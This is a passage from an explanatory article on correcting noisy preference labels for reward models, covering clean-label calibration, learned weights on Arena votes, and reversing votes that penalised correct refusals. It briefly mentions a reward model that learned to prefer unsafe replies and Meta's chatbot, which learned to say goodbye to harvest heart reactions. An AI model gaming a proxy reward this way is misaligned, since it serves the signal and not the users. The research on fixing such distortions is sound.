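An existing method that used no clean labels achieved 75% to 89% of CleanRM's improvement. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of adding clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the reserved set, or 3% of the training data. This benefit was negligible when few labels were wrong and larger when more were.

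The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean labels. Including one would have been useful, because the WorldPM experiments showed that a few thousand deliberate comparisons can be worth hundreds of thousands of forum votes.

In the tests that varied the noise, the average error rate was between 5% and 20%. Missing hearts are a far more extreme case. If an estimated 0.1% of satisfied readers give a heart, $\mu$ is 0.999, and with $\nu$ at 0 each heart counts as 1,000 good labels. If the true rate is 0.2%, each heart should count as 500. The estimate of $\mu$ therefore has to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, which would be difficult with a few thousand clean labels.

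Calling labels "clean" can also hide a choice about whose preferences count. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They treat the practical reply as truly better and votes for the reassuring one as errors. But some people prefer reassurance, and a developer who corrects their votes overrides that preference.

### Weighting votes towards a trusted set

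Instead of estimating error rates, a developer can ask which borrowed labels help a reward model do well on judgements the developer trusts. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, tried this on 155,577 votes from Arena. Each vote has a weight $w_i$, and the reward model minimises

$$L = \sum_i w_i \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on vote $i$. All the weights start at 1. After some training, the method calculates how a slight change in each weight would have altered the finished model's loss on a trusted set of comparisons. It raises the weights that would have reduced this loss, lowers those that would have increased it, and repeats the process. A weight can fall to zero but can't become negative.

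For one trusted set, the researchers used comparisons of answers about mathematics, science and code. Annotators with relevant qualifications had judged some of these, and others came from checking whether the mathematics was correct. With equal weights, the Arena votes produced a loss of 0.663 on new comparisons of this kind, barely better than the 0.693 from giving both answers a 50% chance. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557 and raised the reward model's typical probability for the better answer from about 52% to 57%.

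That experiment used 6,796 trusted comparisons to set the weights. A developer could instead train on them directly, much as other developers fine-tune after pretraining on forum votes. Driss and colleagues compared the options using a smaller set of about 33,000 Arena votes. For every number of trusted comparisons they tried, the best result came from using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data. A developer may therefore need only a few hundred trusted comparisons to set the weights, but more are still useful for training.

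When the researchers added votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, weighting restored the reward model's performance in almost all cases. Weighting also made AI-generated labels more useful. Adding 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human votes didn't improve the reward model when all labels had equal weight, but it did when the weights were learned.

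Setting the weights takes a lot of compute because it means training a reward model repeatedly. Driss and colleagues therefore learned the weights on a model with half a billion parameters and reused them for models of up to 7 billion, where they still helped. They also trained a simple rule that predicts a vote's weight from the texts of the prompt and the replies, so it can weight votes that arrive later. The rule can't distinguish a careful voter from a careless one if both voted on the same pair.

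Weighting can make a reward model ignore a vote but can't reverse the vote. If nearly all Arena voters favour the unsafe reply to a certain kind of request, giving those votes zero weight leaves the model with little to learn from about such requests. The researchers evaluated the reward models but didn't train a chatbot with them, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to one.

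### Reversing votes that a developer rejects

Relabelling can supply the missing examples. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters strongly disliked refusals, including correct refusals of toxic requests. They swapped the chosen and rejected replies in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values for the refusal feature. They then trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on RewardBench 2.

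Accuracy on the safety questions was 8.9% with the original votes, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe replies. Reversing 1,000 votes raised accuracy to 46.2%, while scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. This is a large gain for so few changes, though the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

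The reversals also change the chatbots' rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Arena's ratings with the changed votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points.

Someone had to decide that these votes were wrong. Reversing a vote goes further than deleting it, because it records a preference the voter didn't express. Reversal may well be justified when the request is for help with a crime. It is harder to justify when an adult asked for a sexual story, and a developer making a chatbot for adult fiction might keep that vote unchanged.

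The feature's description also matches the pairs only roughly, so a rule that used the feature to reverse votes automatically could reverse votes against needless refusals along with votes against proper ones. The developer could catch these wrong reversals by reading the pairs, which is manageable for 1,000 of them.

### What each correction needs

| Method | Outside information | Source of the distorted labels in the tests |
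|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | Random swaps, or the same result seen in different positions | Simulated clicks, then real search logs |
| ImplicitRM | None beyond the pretrained model | Likes hidden at random |
| CleanRM | Clean labels for up to 5% of the data | Labels flipped by the researchers |
| Learned weights | Hundreds or thousands of trusted comparisons | Real Arena votes |
| Relabelling | A decision about which votes are wrong | Real Arena votes |

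Randomisation relies least on the developer's judgement, because it measures how the page affected people's clicks without anyone having to define a good answer. But it corrects only for what the developer randomised, so clicks on a misleading title would still count in full.

Clean labels and trusted comparisons can correct errors that the developer hasn't identified, provided the people who make them see enough examples of each error. They also commit the developer to those people's standards. If the comparisons were chosen for correct mathematics, the developer would have little reason to keep sincere votes about warmth or humour, even if people will often use the finished chatbot for casual conversation.

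Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they leave. Meta balanced the hearts against other rewards, which left the labels unchanged. ImplicitRM could attribute the hearts either to users liking the farewell or to their being inclined to react, and the logs would be consistent with both. If annotators judged enough farewells alongside ordinary answers, CleanRM or learned weights could reduce the farewells' advantage. A developer could also decide that a heart on a goodbye isn't a rating of the goodbye and remove those labels. This would take almost no work, but somebody would have to notice the goodbyes first.
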